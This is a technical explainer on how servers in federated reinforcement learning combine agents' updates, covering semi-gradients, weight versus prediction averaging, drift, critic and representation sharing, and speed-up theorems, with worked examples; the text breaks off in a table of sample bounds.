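# Gradient aggregation in federated reinforcement learning: how a server combines agents' updates and what this does to the shared policy

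## What does the server do in federated reinforcement learning?

Federated reinforcement learning trains one decision-making model from the experience of many machines without collecting that experience in one place. Each machine, or agent, acts in its own environment and learns from what happens there. It then sends a central server an update, usually a list of proposed changes to the model's parameters. The server combines the updates into one model and sends it back to the agents. This model defines the global policy, the rule every agent then uses to choose its actions.

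In what Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) call horizontal federated reinforcement learning, in *Federated Reinforcement Learning*, the agents have the same possible states and actions but separate environments, and nothing one agent does affects another's environment. Driving is a standard example. No single car meets every road and every kind of weather, but all cars brake, accelerate and steer, so what one car learns on ice could help another that has never driven on any. In the vertical kind, the agents share one environment and each observes only part of it. Averaging updates makes direct sense in the horizontal kind, because every agent can run the same network on the same sort of input. If the environments also behave identically, the arrangement amounts to collecting experience in parallel for one decision problem, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey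 of uses in mobile networks.

### States, rewards and values

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a numerical reward r and moves to a next state s'. Its policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

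Two functions describe how good a policy is. V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows the policy. Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a, whatever the policy would have chosen, and follows the policy afterwards. The Q function of the best possible policy, Q*, obeys a recursion known as the Bellman equation:

Q*(s,a) = E[ r + γ max Q*(s',a') ]

Here E is the average over random outcomes, and the maximum is over the actions a' available in the next state. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

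The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the discount factor γ with a corridor of three cells and an exit at each end, where only the lower exit gives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, moving down is worth 1 in the cell next to that exit, 0.9 in the middle cell and 0.81 in the farthest cell. With γ = 0, the last two values would be 0. With γ = 1, up and down would look equally good in the middle cell, because the agent could go up first and still get the full reward later.

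### The update a value network sends

An agent does not know Q* and has to estimate it from the transitions (s, a, r, s') it lives through. The classic method, Q-learning, keeps a table with one estimate for each pair of state and action. After each transition the agent computes the temporal-difference error,

δ = r + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a)

The first two terms together form the target, a new estimate of the action's value based on the reward received and the state that followed. A positive δ means the action turned out better than the table's estimate. The agent adds η·δ to the entry, where the learning rate η is a small positive number. If the agent keeps visiting every state-action pair and lowers η at a suitable pace, the table converges to Q*.

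Tables are useless when the state is a camera image, because the same image hardly ever comes twice. A value network, a neural network with parameters θ, then computes Q(s,a;θ). To find its update, write y for the target, take the squared error ½(y − Q(s,a;θ))², and differentiate with respect to θ while holding y constant. The downhill direction is

g = δ · ∇Q(s,a;θ)

where ∇Q is the gradient, the vector showing how the estimate responds to each parameter. The gradient picks out which parameters to move and δ supplies the sign and the size. Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use this update, averaged over a small batch of stored transitions. A table is the special case in which each entry is its own parameter: the gradient is 1 at the entry for (s,a) and 0 everywhere else, and the old Q-learning rule comes back.

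Q-learning holds the target y constant, even though y contains Q(s',a';θ) and so changes whenever θ does. The full derivative would give δ·(∇Q(s,a) − γ∇Q(s',a*)), where a* is the best next action. Q-learning drops the second term, so its update is called a semi-gradient. This update is not the gradient of any objective function, and with a neural network it can diverge. Practitioners accept this because semi-gradient methods usually learn much faster and can learn at every step without waiting for an episode to end, according to course notes from McGill University (2022). The Deep Q-Network (DQN), the algorithm that made value networks practical for video games, reduces the risk of divergence by computing the target from an older copy of the network, which keeps the targets fixed between occasional refreshes of that copy.

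In ordinary optimisation, the mean of several gradients is the gradient of the mean objective, which justifies averaging them on the server. Semi-gradients have no such objective, so the justification for averaging them is weaker. If all agents start from the same θ and use equally many samples, the mean of their semi-gradients equals the semi-gradient a single learner would compute from the pooled samples.

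### From values to actions

The simplest way to choose actions from Q-values is to take the action with the highest value in the current state. This greedy policy has no parameters of its own. An update to the Q-values changes behaviour only when it changes which action ranks first, and then the change is abrupt. A purely greedy agent would never discover that it had underrated an action, so agents usually pick a random action with some small probability ε.

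The other route uses two networks. A policy network, the actor, chooses actions, and a value network, the critic, evaluates them. The evaluation is based on the advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. The critic only needs to estimate V, because r + γV(s') − V(s) is a one-sample estimate of the advantage. When this estimate is positive, the actor makes the action more probable. The critic should learn faster than the actor, so that the actor learns from value estimates that have nearly settled. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning Federated Learning* (Cheruiyot, Kiprotich and colleagues, 2025) gives the convergence theorem behind this advice. In a federated system, the agents may send updates for the actor, the critic or both.

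An agent can also train a policy network without any critic. The REINFORCE algorithm plays B whole episodes and computes, in the form that Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, give for federated agents,

g = (1/B) Σₖ [ Σₕ ∇log π(aₕ|sₕ;θ) ] · [ Rₖ − b ]

The index k runs over episodes and h over the steps within an episode; Rₖ is the discounted return of episode k, and b is a constant baseline. If Rₖ exceeds b, the update makes every action in the episode more likely, including the bad ones. Telling good actions from bad therefore takes many episodes, and the estimates are noisy. However, g does estimate the gradient of the expected return, so here the mean over agents has its textbook meaning as an estimate of the gradient of their average expected return.

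### One round

Training goes in rounds, and Fang and colleagues divide each round into three steps:

1. The server sends the current parameters θ to all agents or to a selection of them.
2. Each agent i acts in its own environment, starting from θ, and computes an update gᵢ.
3. The server collects the updates and sets θ ← θ + η·A(g₁,…,gₙ).

The function A is the aggregation rule, which takes n vectors and returns one, usually their mean, (g₁ + … + gₙ)/n. Step 3 has a plus sign because each g points in the direction that its agent estimates is an improvement. Agents may also take several local steps before they report, which reduces the number of communication rounds but lets their parameters drift apart.

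To see the effect of taking the mean, suppose the model is a table, with γ = 0.9 and η = 0.5. In some state s, the server's estimates are Q(s,a) = 4.0 and Q(s,b) = 4.2, so the greedy policy picks action b. In this round, three agents each explore by trying action a once in s.

| Agent | Reward | Best Q in the next state | Target | Update for Q(s,a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 | +1.5 |
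| 2 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 3.5 | −0.5 |

The mean update is 0.5, so the server raises Q(s,a) by 0.25, to 4.25. Q(s,a) is now higher than Q(s,b), so all three agents will now prefer a in this state.

Agent 3 will also prefer action a, although its own experience alone would have lowered the entry to 3.75. Averaging corrects agent 3's mistake if it merely had bad luck, but gives it a worse policy if a really does lead somewhere worse in its environment. The server cannot distinguish these cases from the number −0.5. It also cannot check that agent 3 ever took the action, which makes it possible for agents to send manipulated updates.

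Each round also changes the data the agents collect next, because those data depend on the agents' behaviour, which the server's update alters. Photographs stored on a phone, by contrast, stay the same when the server updates the model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* lists these changing data among the field's difficulties, since classical analyses of federated learning typically assume that each participant's data follow a fixed distribution.

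### Why agents send updates and not experience

Fang and colleagues give two reasons for agents not to send the server their raw transitions, even though the server could then in principle do all the learning itself. Sending them may require too much communication, especially for small connected devices, and some data, such as medical records, may have to stay with their owner.

Sending updates instead of experience reduces what an agent exposes, but it does not guarantee secrecy. *Federated Reinforcement Distillation with Proxy Experience Memory* (2019) points out that an agent's experience memory holds every state it observed along with what its policy did there. For a hospital, that is close to a patient file. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), McMahan, Moore and colleagues observe that an update can never contain more information than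 the data behind it and will generally contain much less. It can still be revealing. In their example of a simple model with one parameter per word, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words a user typed. Updates to a Q table reveal information in the same way. In the round above, the server learns that each agent claims to have tried a in state s. Such details are harder to recover from the updates of large neural networks, though McMahan and colleagues note that attacks remain possible.

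Whether sending updates uses less bandwidth than sending experience depends on the task. In the Atari experiments of Nair and colleagues, each learner's memory held a million frames of 84 by 84 pixels, about 7 gigabytes at one byte per pixel. Their network has about 1.7 million parameters, counted from its published layers, or just under 7 megabytes. At the upload speed of 1 megabyte per second that McMahan and colleagues assume for phones, the memory would take two hours to send and an update seven seconds. But the agent sends an update every round, so after about a thousand rounds it has sent as much data as the memory holds. With small sensors, sending updates may never save bandwidth. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Transfer Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, trained model cars that made four decisions a second from 60 distance readings. In the two minutes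 between server averages, a car gathered roughly 30,000 numbers of experience, while its two networks held about 80,000 parameters, so the reason for sending parameters in that case has to be privacy.

### Where the design came from

Servers were collecting gradients from value networks before the term "federated learning" existed. DQN took 12 to 14 days on one graphics processor to learn a single Atari game, and in 2015 Nair and colleagues at Google DeepMind built Gorila to shorten this. It ran 100 bundles in parallel, each with its own copy of the game, its own memory and a learner that computed gradients from that memory. The learners sent their gradients to a parameter server, which was spread over 31 machines and held the master copy of the Q-network. Only gradients and parameters passed between bundles, to increase speed rather than to protect privacy.

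Gorila trained for about half as long as single-processor DQN and beat it on 41 of 49 games when play began from positions taken from a human professional's games. It beat DQN on 31 of 49 from the ordinary starting positions, so the result depends partly on the choice of test. On most games, Gorila reached DQN's level about ten times faster.

Gorila's server applied gradients asynchronously instead of waiting for a round of updates from every learner, so it never had a complete set g₁,…,gₙ to average. Stale gradients were therefore a problem, and the server discarded any older than a set limit. Each learner also discarded its own gradients when the corresponding loss was several standard deviations above its running average. This was an early form of outlier removal, but it relied on learners being honest because they did the filtering themselves.

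McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced the name federated learning and the synchronous round in 2016. They had in mind supervised tasks on phones, such as recognising images and predicting the next word. In each round, the server picks a random fraction of the devices and averages what they return, weighted by how many training examples each device holds. They noted that averaging gradients and then taking one step gives the same result as letting each device take that step and averaging the resulting models. Averaging models also allows each device to take many steps before it reports. This method is called federated averaging, or FedAvg, and in their experiments it needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than synchronised gradient descent.

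The first papers to combine federated learning with reinforcement learning appeared around 2019, and they differed on what the server should combine and whether to have one at all. In *Federated Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhuo, Feng and colleagues (2019) had two agents exchange the outputs of their Q-networks, with random noise added for privacy, and feed them into a small shared network. Their motivating example was two hospitals that hold different measurements of the same patients, where one hospital never learns how the treatment turned out. This is closer to vertical federated reinforcement learning, and averaging the agents' parameters would make little sense here.

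*Lifelong Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and Liu, 2019) used a server to combine the Q-networks of robots learning to navigate, but without averaging their parameters. The server generated artificial sensor readings, ran every robot's network on them, and trained a new network on the blended scores. Networks whose scores strongly favored one action got more weight, so scores of 20, 20, 100, 10 and 10 for five actions counted for more than scores of 85, 85, 84, 83 and 86. This assumes that a network that strongly favors one action has learned to navigate well, which may not be true if its robot has trained in only one building.

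Liang and colleagues' agents were three model cars and a driving simulator, each training an actor and a critic to steer around obstacles. Every two minutes, the server simply replaced the shared networks with the arithmetic mean of all the agents' parameters. The cars kept 27% more distance from obstacles and had 42% fewer collisions. They fetched the shared networks every three minutes, independently of the server's updates, and each fetch overwrote whatever a car had learned since the server last collected its parameters.

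## Is it better to average gradients, weights or predictions?

Gorila's learners sent gradients to their server, while the model cars of Liang and colleagues sent all their parameters, or weights. McMahan and colleagues noted that both methods give the same shared model if every agent takes one plain gradient step per round. The methods differ once agents take several local steps. Averaging weights then pulls the model away from the joint optimum if the agents' objectives differ, and the average of two neural networks may compute something quite unlike either of them. Averaging the networks' predictions avoids this second problem, but differing objectives still pull the result away from the joint optimum.

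### One local step or several

Suppose all agents start a round from the same parameters θ, and agent i takes one step to θᵢ = θ + η·gᵢ. The mean of the results is

(1/n) Σ θᵢ = θ + η · (1/n) Σ gᵢ

The server would reach the same point by averaging the gradients and taking the step itself. This argument assumes only that the step is proportional to the gradient, so it also applies to the semi-gradients of Q-learning.

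Averaging weights and averaging gradients stop being equivalent at the second local step. Agent i computes its second gradient at its own weights, θ + η·gᵢ, whereas a server that averages gradients after every step has all agents compute their second gradients at the same point. Xu, Li and colleagues (2021) compare the two rules for reinforcement learning in *The Gradient Convergence Bound of Federated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Efficient Communication*. Their agents also take different numbers of local steps per round, because some need longer to collect the experience for a step. Xu, Li and colleagues propose two ways to limit the divergence. Agents can give less weight to gradients that come later in the round, or they can mix their gradients with those of their neighbours before each local step, which requires extra communication.

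With an adaptive optimizer, averaging gradients and averaging weights can give different results after just one step. Adam, for example, divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large its gradients have been, so its first step is about η whatever the gradient's size. Say three agents compute gradients of +10, −1 and −1 for some parameter. The mean is +2.7, and a server that feeds this mean to Adam raises the parameter by η. If the agents run Adam themselves, one raises the parameter by η and two lower it by η, so averaging their weights lowers it by η/3.

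### Drift on two quadratics

A simple example with two agents and one parameter x shows the effect of drift. Agent 1 has the loss ½x², with curvature 1 and its optimum at 0. Agent 2 has the loss (3/2)(x − 1)², with curvature 3 and its optimum at 1. Their mean loss is lowest where x + 3(x − 1) = 0, which gives x = 0.75.

With a step size of 0.1, each local step multiplies agent 1's distance from its optimum by 0.9 and agent 2's by 0.7. After K local steps from a shared x, the agents are at 0.9ᴷ·x and 1 + 0.7ᴷ·(x − 1). Training settles where the mean of these two positions is x again:

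x = (1 − 0.7ᴷ) / [(1 − 0.9ᴷ) + (1 − 0.7ᴷ)]

| Local steps per round | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | endless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging settles at | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Mean loss there | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.194 | 0.210 | 0.235 | 0.250 |

In a single step, agent 2's gradient is three times as large as agent 1's at the same distance from its optimum, and the joint optimum reflects this difference. After many local steps, each agent has reached its own optimum, so the average counts the two equally, and further rounds lead back to the same point. Smaller steps reduce this error but make less progress per round. With a step size of 0.01, ten local steps per round settle at 0.73. Drift leaves no lasting error if the two curvatures are equal or if both agents have the same optimum.

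In value learning with a Q table, if the target is held constant, the curvature for each entry is the share of the agent's samples that fall on that entry. Averaging gradients therefore gives more influence to agents that visit a state often, while averaging weights after long local training gives agents that rarely visit it just as much influence as the others.

Zhu and Gong (2025) isolate drift as a separate term in a convergence proof for a federated actor-critic algorithm (*Single-Loop Federated Actor-Critic across Heterogeneous Environments*). Drift is the difference between an agent's gradient at its current parameters and its gradient at the parameters the server last sent.

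### Why the average of two networks can fail

The quadratics have only one parameter. Neural networks have a further problem, because different weights can compute the same function. Write relu(z) for the function that returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A network with two hidden units can compute f(x) = x as relu(x) − relu(−x). Now take a second network with the same two units in the opposite order:

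| | Input weights | Output weights | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | x |
| Network B | −1, +1 | −1, +1 | x |
| Average of the weights | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The two networks agree on every input, so the average of their predictions is x. The network with the averaged weights returns 0 everywhere. If these were value networks, two agents that agreed exactly would get back a model that assigns every state a value of 0. Larger networks can be mismatched in far more ways. The units in a hidden layer of 64 can be ordered in about 10⁸⁹ ways that all compute the same function.

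Federated averaging mostly avoids this problem because all agents start each round from the same weights. Each hidden unit therefore starts the round representing the same feature in every agent's network, and a few small steps do not change which feature it represents. A small change d in the weights changes the network's output by roughly ∇f·d, which is linear in d. As long as this approximation holds, averaging the agents' weights also averages their networks' outputs.

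For example, suppose two agents start from network A. One raises the first input weight from 1 to 1.2, and the other raises the first output weight from 1 to 1.2. Both networks then compute 1.2x for positive x. Averaging makes both weights 1.1, so the averaged network computes 1.21x. The slope is off by only 0.01, but this error grows with the square of the weight changes, so the problem returns when agents train locally for a long time.

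When the agents' network weights have diverged, the server can try to match up the hidden units before averaging. Pereira and Amini (2025), in *Heterogeneous Federated Reinforcement Learning Using Wasserstein Barycenters*, describe earlier work of this kind and propose a different alternative to the mean. Their rule treats each layer's weights as a pile of mass and looks for the pile that takes the least work to reach from all the agents' piles. They tested it on CartPole, where an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, and gave each agent a pole of a different length. Their rule did better than federated averaging early on, but the two performed about equally after 450 of 600 episodes, and their rule takes longer to compute. They report no repeated runs, so the early advantage may be due to chance.

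### Averaging predictions

The server can also average what the networks predict and leave their weights alone. Hou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FedQHD*, do this with a value function that is linear in everything the agent learns. A fixed encoder Φ turns the state into a long list of numbers, in their case up to 10,000 cosines of random combinations of the state variables. Each action a has a weight vector wₐ, and

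Q(s,a) = Φ(s)·wₐ

If all agents use the same encoder, the mean of their Q-values is Φ(s) times the mean of their weight vectors. Averaging weights therefore gives the same Q-values as averaging predictions, even after many local steps.

If the encoders differ, the weight vectors differ in length and meaning, and the server cannot average them. It instead draws up a list of m anchor states, which Hou and colleagues took from random play. A round then has four steps:

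1. Each agent trains locally.
2. It sends the server its Q-value for every action in every anchor state.
3. The server averages these tables entry by entry and returns the result, Q̄.
4. Each agent i looks for weights that reproduce Q̄ with its own encoder, by minimising Σⱼ (Φᵢ(sⱼ)·wₐ − Q̄(sⱼ,a))² + λ‖wₐ‖² for each action.

Step 4 is a ridge regression, in which the penalty λ keeps the weights small. It has an exact solution, so each agent solves one system of linear equations per round, and the server only averages. The messages can also be short. On CartPole, a message with 200 anchor states and two actions contains 400 numbers, compared with 20,000 weights for the largest encoder.

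Distillation uses the same exchange with ordinary neural networks. Step 4 has no exact solution for these networks, so each agent runs gradient descent until its outputs are close to the averaged ones. In Liu, Wang and Liu's system, the server did something similar when it trained a new network on the robots' blended scores. Distillation works with any architecture, but it adds a second training loop to every round and more settings to tune.

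Hou and colleagues trained five agents with different encoders for 600 episodes and repeated this with three random seeds. The table gives the average reward over the last 100 episodes. The distillation agents used ordinary value networks (DQNs), and the others used the linear value function.

| | CartPole | Acrobot | LunarLander | MountainCar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent alone | 24 | −495 | −175 | −200 |
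| Weights cut to the shortest length, then averaged | 113 | −281 | −25 | −173 |
| Distillation | 149 | −89 | 131 | −174 |
| FedQHD | 351 | −103 | 102 | −162 |

Both ways of averaging predictions clearly beat training alone, and neither beats the other overall. FedQHD's large lead on CartPole probably comes more from the model than from the aggregation, because a single learner with all agents' data scored 459 with the linear value function and only 204 with a DQN. FedQHD also took less computing time than distillation on all four tasks, although the paper's text and table give different numbers of minutes.

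There are two reasons to be careful with these numbers. First, in runs where all agents shared one encoder, there was nothing to cut off, so the method in the second row should have matched FedQHD. Instead, it scored 231 on CartPole and FedQHD scored 466. Something other than the aggregation rule must have differed between these runs, and it could affect the other comparisons too. Second, the runs in the table used 200 anchor states for encoders with 500 to 10,000 features, although the paper recommends at least as many anchors as features. With fewer anchors, many weight vectors fit Q̄ equally well, and matching Q̄ at the anchors does little to determine the values in other states. In a separate CartPole test with 512 features, learning was unstable below 512 anchors and reliable above.

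Averaging predictions does not eliminate drift. In the example with two quadratics, the model's only prediction is x itself, so averaging weights is the same as averaging predictions, and with ten local steps x still settles at 0.60. Hou and colleagues' agents train for 50 episodes between averages, which is long enough to drift apart if their environments differ, although the paper says the method eliminates drift when agents share an encoder.

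### Sharing the critic, the actor or both

Actor-critic agents have two networks, and the server can average one without the other. If it averages only the critics, each agent keeps its own policy. But a critic estimates the return of one policy in one environment. If a skilled agent can expect a return of 10 from some state and a weak one 2, their averaged critic predicts about 6, which is wrong for both.

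Only some of these errors bias the actor's update, which uses r + γV(s') − V(s). An error in V(s) shifts the estimate for every action in that state by the same amount, which adds noise but does not change the expected policy gradient. An error in V(s') does harm if it is larger for some next states than for others, because it then changes which action looks best.

*FAuNO* (Metelo, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) shares only the critic. Its agents are computers in a network that decide whether to process a task themselves or pass it to a neighbour. Each computer's best choice depends on its own speed and position, which is a reason to keep actors local, while the shared critic is meant to discourage selfish behaviour. The server updates the critic as soon as enough different agents have reported, so slow agents do not hold up the rest. In simulated networks with a realistic layout, FAuNO completed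 92–97% of tasks, compared with 67–94% for a method that averages one value network for all agents. However, that method also used a different learning algorithm and waited for all agents in each round, so the gap can't be attributed to local actors alone. In randomly laid out networks, sending each task to the shortest queue completed more tasks than FAuNO.

*DeFRiS* (2026), a scheduling system for connected devices, takes the opposite approach. Its agents combine their actors, but each keeps its own critic and shares only information about the direction in which the critics are changing. When the agents averaged their critics' parameters instead, the critics no longer modelled their local conditions accurately. Averaging critics can therefore be harmful, at least if agents see very different states.

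Zhu and Gong share both networks. In each round, the agents improve a common critic through several rounds of averaging, then take one averaged policy-gradient step. Because all agents follow the same policy, their critics evaluate the same behaviour, and only the environments differ. This difference leaves an error in the convergence bound that more training does not remove. The error grows with the gap between the agents' gradients and disappears when the environments are identical. In experiments on CartPole and LunarLander, returns also fell as the environments became less alike. Zhu and Gong did not test sharing only one of the networks.

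When both networks are shared, the order of the local updates also matters. *The Actor-Critic Update Order Matters for PPO in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies PPO, a popular actor-critic algorithm that limits how far one update can change the policy. PPO agents usually update the critic first, so by the time a federated agent updates its actor, its critic has already moved towards its own environment. If the agent updates the actor first, it judges its actions with the critic that all agents have just received. This order did better in every environment tested, with federated averaging and with two variants designed to reduce drift.

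### Sharing only a representation

Agents can also split each network and share only the part that is likely to be useful everywhere. Wang, Yang and Su (2026), in *Collaborative Yet Personalized Policy Training*, write agent k's value function as

Vₖ(s) = φ(s)ᵀ B ωₖ

Here φ(s) is a fixed list of features, the matrix B compresses them into a shorter list, and the vector ωₖ turns that list into a value. The server averages B, while each agent keeps its ωₖ and actor local. Wang and colleagues prove that the errors shrink with more rounds and more agents, even if the environments differ. The proof assumes that one B suits every agent under every policy, and that agents can restart a simulator whenever they need to.

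In a test of a related design on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, six PPO agents shared the layers that process the observation, and each kept its own output layers for the actor and the critic. All agents had the same physics, but each agent's environment reordered and rescaled the three joint torques, so the same output could move the knee for one agent and the hip for another. All results are averages over three seeds after 400,000 steps per agent.

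When three agents had each reordering, averaging the whole network gave about 1.5 times the return of training alone, and sharing only the common layers gave about 2 times. When all six agents had different reorderings, averaging the whole network gave only 0.7 times the return of training alone, while sharing only the common layers gave 2.6 times. When only the common layers were shared, the part kept local held 1,031 of the network's 69,895 parameters, or about 1.5%.

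The test favours this design, because an output layer can undo a reordering of the torques by reordering its own rows. Differences in physics, such as a heavier leg, may be harder for a small local part to compensate for. The tested network also differs from the one in the proof, because its actor and critic share their first layers with each other and with the other agents.

The shared layers also helped new agents. On the ordinary Hopper task, an agent that kept these layers frozen and trained only new output layers reached a return of 1,328, compared with 245 for an agent that started from scratch.

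*FedCritic-MIMO* (Farajzadeh and Erol-Kantarci, 2026) applies a similar split to mobile networks without a server. Neighbouring base stations exchange part of their critics directly and keep the rest, along with their actors, local. Each station sends only the largest changes, and only when they seem worth sending. This cut the traffic from these exchanges by about 76% compared with exchanging everything. In simulations, the stations reached a higher total data rate than stations that learned alone or were trained centrally.

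### When agents see the world on different scales

Agents can learn different weights for the same feature because their inputs are on different scales. Suppose agent 2's sensor readings are ten times as large as agent 1's. To compute the same feature, agent 1 needs a weight of 1 and agent 2 needs a weight of 0.1. The average is 0.55, which makes the feature about half as large as it should be for agent 1 and 5.5 times as large as it should be for agent 2.

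The usual remedy is for the agent to normalize each reading by subtracting the running mean and dividing by the running standard deviation. In *Personalized Observation Normalization for Federated Reinforcement Learning in Simulation Environments with Heterogeneity*, Pang, Ni and Zhong (2025) let each agent keep its own mean and variance, while the server averages the actor and the critic. They trained three simulated robots with legs of different lengths in each of three tasks, and repeated every experiment with five seeds. The table shows the agents' average best return.

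| | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, raw observations | 1,923 | 2,168 | 2,304 |
| Averaged, raw observations | 2,239 | 3,370 | 2,931 |
| Averaged, each agent's own normalization | 3,938 | 4,354 | 3,532 |

Normalization raised the return of the averaged agents by 76%, 29% and 21%. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from better averaging, because normalization often also helps PPO agents that train alone, and Pang and colleagues did not test whether it did so here.

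They also tried sharing the statistics on HalfCheetah, and training became unstable. This may have been partly because the server averaged the agents' variances, which ignores the differences between their means. If two agents' readings have means of 0 and 10 and a variance of 1 each, the averaged variance is 1, but the variance of the pooled readings is 26. Normalizing with the averaged mean and variance puts the agents' inputs at around −5 and +5, when they should be near zero. Using the pooled variance would put them at about −1 and +1.

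## How much faster do agents learn together when their environments are the same?

If all agents face the same environment, they have the same optimal policy, and the server combines their updates only to reduce noise. Suppose each of n agents sends the true gradient plus independent noise with variance σ². The mean of the n gradients then has variance σ²/n, so averaging over 16 agents cuts a standard deviation of 2 to 0.5. A single agent would need to average 16 of its own gradients to reach the same precision, so each of the 16 agents needs only a sixteenth as many samples as it would alone, which is a linear speed-up.

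This calculation assumes that the agents' noise is independent. If the noise of any two agents has correlation ρ, the variance of the mean is σ²·(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With ρ = 0.1, 16 agents reduce the standard deviation from 2 to only 0.79, and adding more agents cannot reduce it below 0.63.

### Why value learning is a harder case

Even if the agents are independent of each other, value learning differs from averaging noisy measurements in three ways.

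Successive samples in a trajectory are correlated because each state depends on the one before. If the noise in neighbouring steps has a correlation of 0.9, and this falls by the same factor with every further step, then averaging 1,000 steps reduces noise about as much as averaging 53 independent samples. Sixteen independent trajectories still provide the equivalent of 16 times as many independent samples as one. But if all agents start in the same state, their early samples overrepresent states near it, and averaging across agents does not correct this.

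Each agent's target also includes the shared table's current estimate of the next state's value. If that estimate is too high by 2, then with γ = 0.9 every agent's target is too high by 1.8, and so is the mean of the targets. Only further updates can remove this error.

The Q-learning target takes a maximum over noisy estimates, which biases it upward. Suppose the next state offers two actions that are both worth exactly 0, and an agent's estimates of them have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The larger estimate is then 0.56 on average. If 16 agents each take their own maximum and the server averages the results, the expected overestimate is still 0.56. If the server averages the estimates before taking the maximum, the standard deviation of their errors falls to 0.25 and the expected overestimate falls to 0.14. How often the agents synchronize therefore affects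 the bias even when their environments are identical.

### What the speed-up theorems guarantee

Khodadadian, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Reinforcement Learning: Linear Speedup under Markovian Sampling*, gave the first proof of a linear speed-up for agents that learn from correlated trajectories and take several local steps per round. Each agent follows one long trajectory and updates its own estimates after every step. After every K steps, the server replaces all agents' estimates with their mean. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the expected squared error after T steps is at most

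C₁·(1 − C₀η)ᵀ/η + C₂·η/n + C₃·(K − 1)·η² + C₄·η³

where the constants depend on the problem but not on n, K or the learning rate η. The first term is what remains of the initial error. The second is the noise, which averaging divides by n. The third comes from the local steps. More agents do not reduce it, but it contains η², so a small learning rate makes it negligible.

If η is about 1/T, the noise term is about 1/(nT), which is the linear speed-up. The term for local steps is then about K/T², which is no larger than the noise term as long as K is at most T/n, so the agents need only about n rounds in total. For example, ten agents that take 100,000 steps each could average their tables once every 10,000 steps.

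The proof assumes that the agents' trajectories are independent and that their data-collection policies stay fixed. For Q-learning, every agent must also keep visiting every state-action pair. The Q-learning theorem covers only the version that stores its values in a table, because Q-learning with function approximation can diverge. For policy evaluation, where agents estimate the value of a given policy, the proof also covers value functions that are linear in a list of features. *Federated TD Learning over Finite-Rate Erasure Channels* (2023) studies the same speed-up for policy evaluation when the agents' connections have limited capacity and lose some messages.

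A linear speed-up means that doubling the number of agents halves the samples each of them needs. It does not mean that a small group beats a single agent. In a problem with S states and A actions, the bound of Khodadadian and colleagues for Q-learning is about

S² / (n·μ_min⁵·(1 − γ)⁹·ε²)

samples per agent. Here ε is the largest error allowed in any entry of the table, and μ_min is the smallest share of its steps that any agent spends on any state-action pair. Woo, Joshi and Chi (2023), in *The Blessing of Heterogeneity in Federated Q-Learning*, compared this with the best bound for a single agent, 1/(μ_min·(1 − γ)⁴·ε²). The federated bound is lower only if n exceeds about S⁶A⁴/(1 − γ)⁵. With 10 states, 2 actions and γ = 0.9, that is 1.6 trillion agents. Smaller groups may well learn faster in practice, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

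Woo and colleagues proved much tighter bounds. In their simplest setting, every agent has a simulator and draws one transition from every state-action pair at each step. Each agent needs about SA/(n·(1 − γ)⁵·ε²) samples, whereas one agent with ordinary Q-learning needs SA/((1 − γ)⁴·ε²). The federated bound is lower once n exceeds about 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 agents for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) still give this threshold for the algorithm in their monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*.

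None of these theorems covers neural networks. The nearest evidence for neural networks is Gorila's roughly tenfold speedup with 100 learners. That is far below linear, although stale gradients may explain part of the shortfall.

### Equal weights or weights based on visits

Agents without a simulator learn only about the states and actions they try. Suppose two agents start a round with an estimate of 0 for a state-action pair whose true value is 10. One agent visits the pair 100 times and raises its estimate to 10. The other never visits it, so its estimate stays at 0. The server gets 5 if it averages the two estimates equally, and 10 if it weights them by visits.

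The error in the equal average halves each round. In the next round, the first agent moves from 5 to 10 again, so the new average is 7.5. But if only one of 20 agents ever visits the pair, each round removes 5% of the remaining error, so it takes 90 rounds to reduce the error to 1% of its original size.

Woo and colleagues propose importance averaging, in which the server weights the agents separately for each entry of the table. If agent i has visited the pair Nᵢ times since the last round, its weight is

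wᵢ = (1 − η)^(−Nᵢ) / Σⱼ (1 − η)^(−Nⱼ)

Each visit multiplies the old estimate's share in the agent's entry by 1 − η. After Nᵢ visits, that share is (1 − η)^Nᵢ, and the agent's weight is inversely proportional to it. With η = 0.1, the first agent in the example gets about 37,600 times the weight of the second, so the average is very close to 10. Agents with the same number of visits get equal weights.

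The two rules differ in how much of the old estimate remains after a round. Under equal averaging, the fraction that remains is the ordinary mean of each agent's fraction, so if 19 of 20 agents never visit the pair, at least 95% of the old estimate remains. Under importance averaging, it is the harmonic mean, which is at most (1 − η)^N̄, where N̄ is the mean number of visits per agent. Progress therefore depends on how often the agents visit the pair on average, even if some never do.

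The sample bounds from 2023 reflect this:

| Rule | Samples per agent |
|---|---|
| Equal averaging | C / (n·μ_min·(1 − γ)⁵·ε²) |
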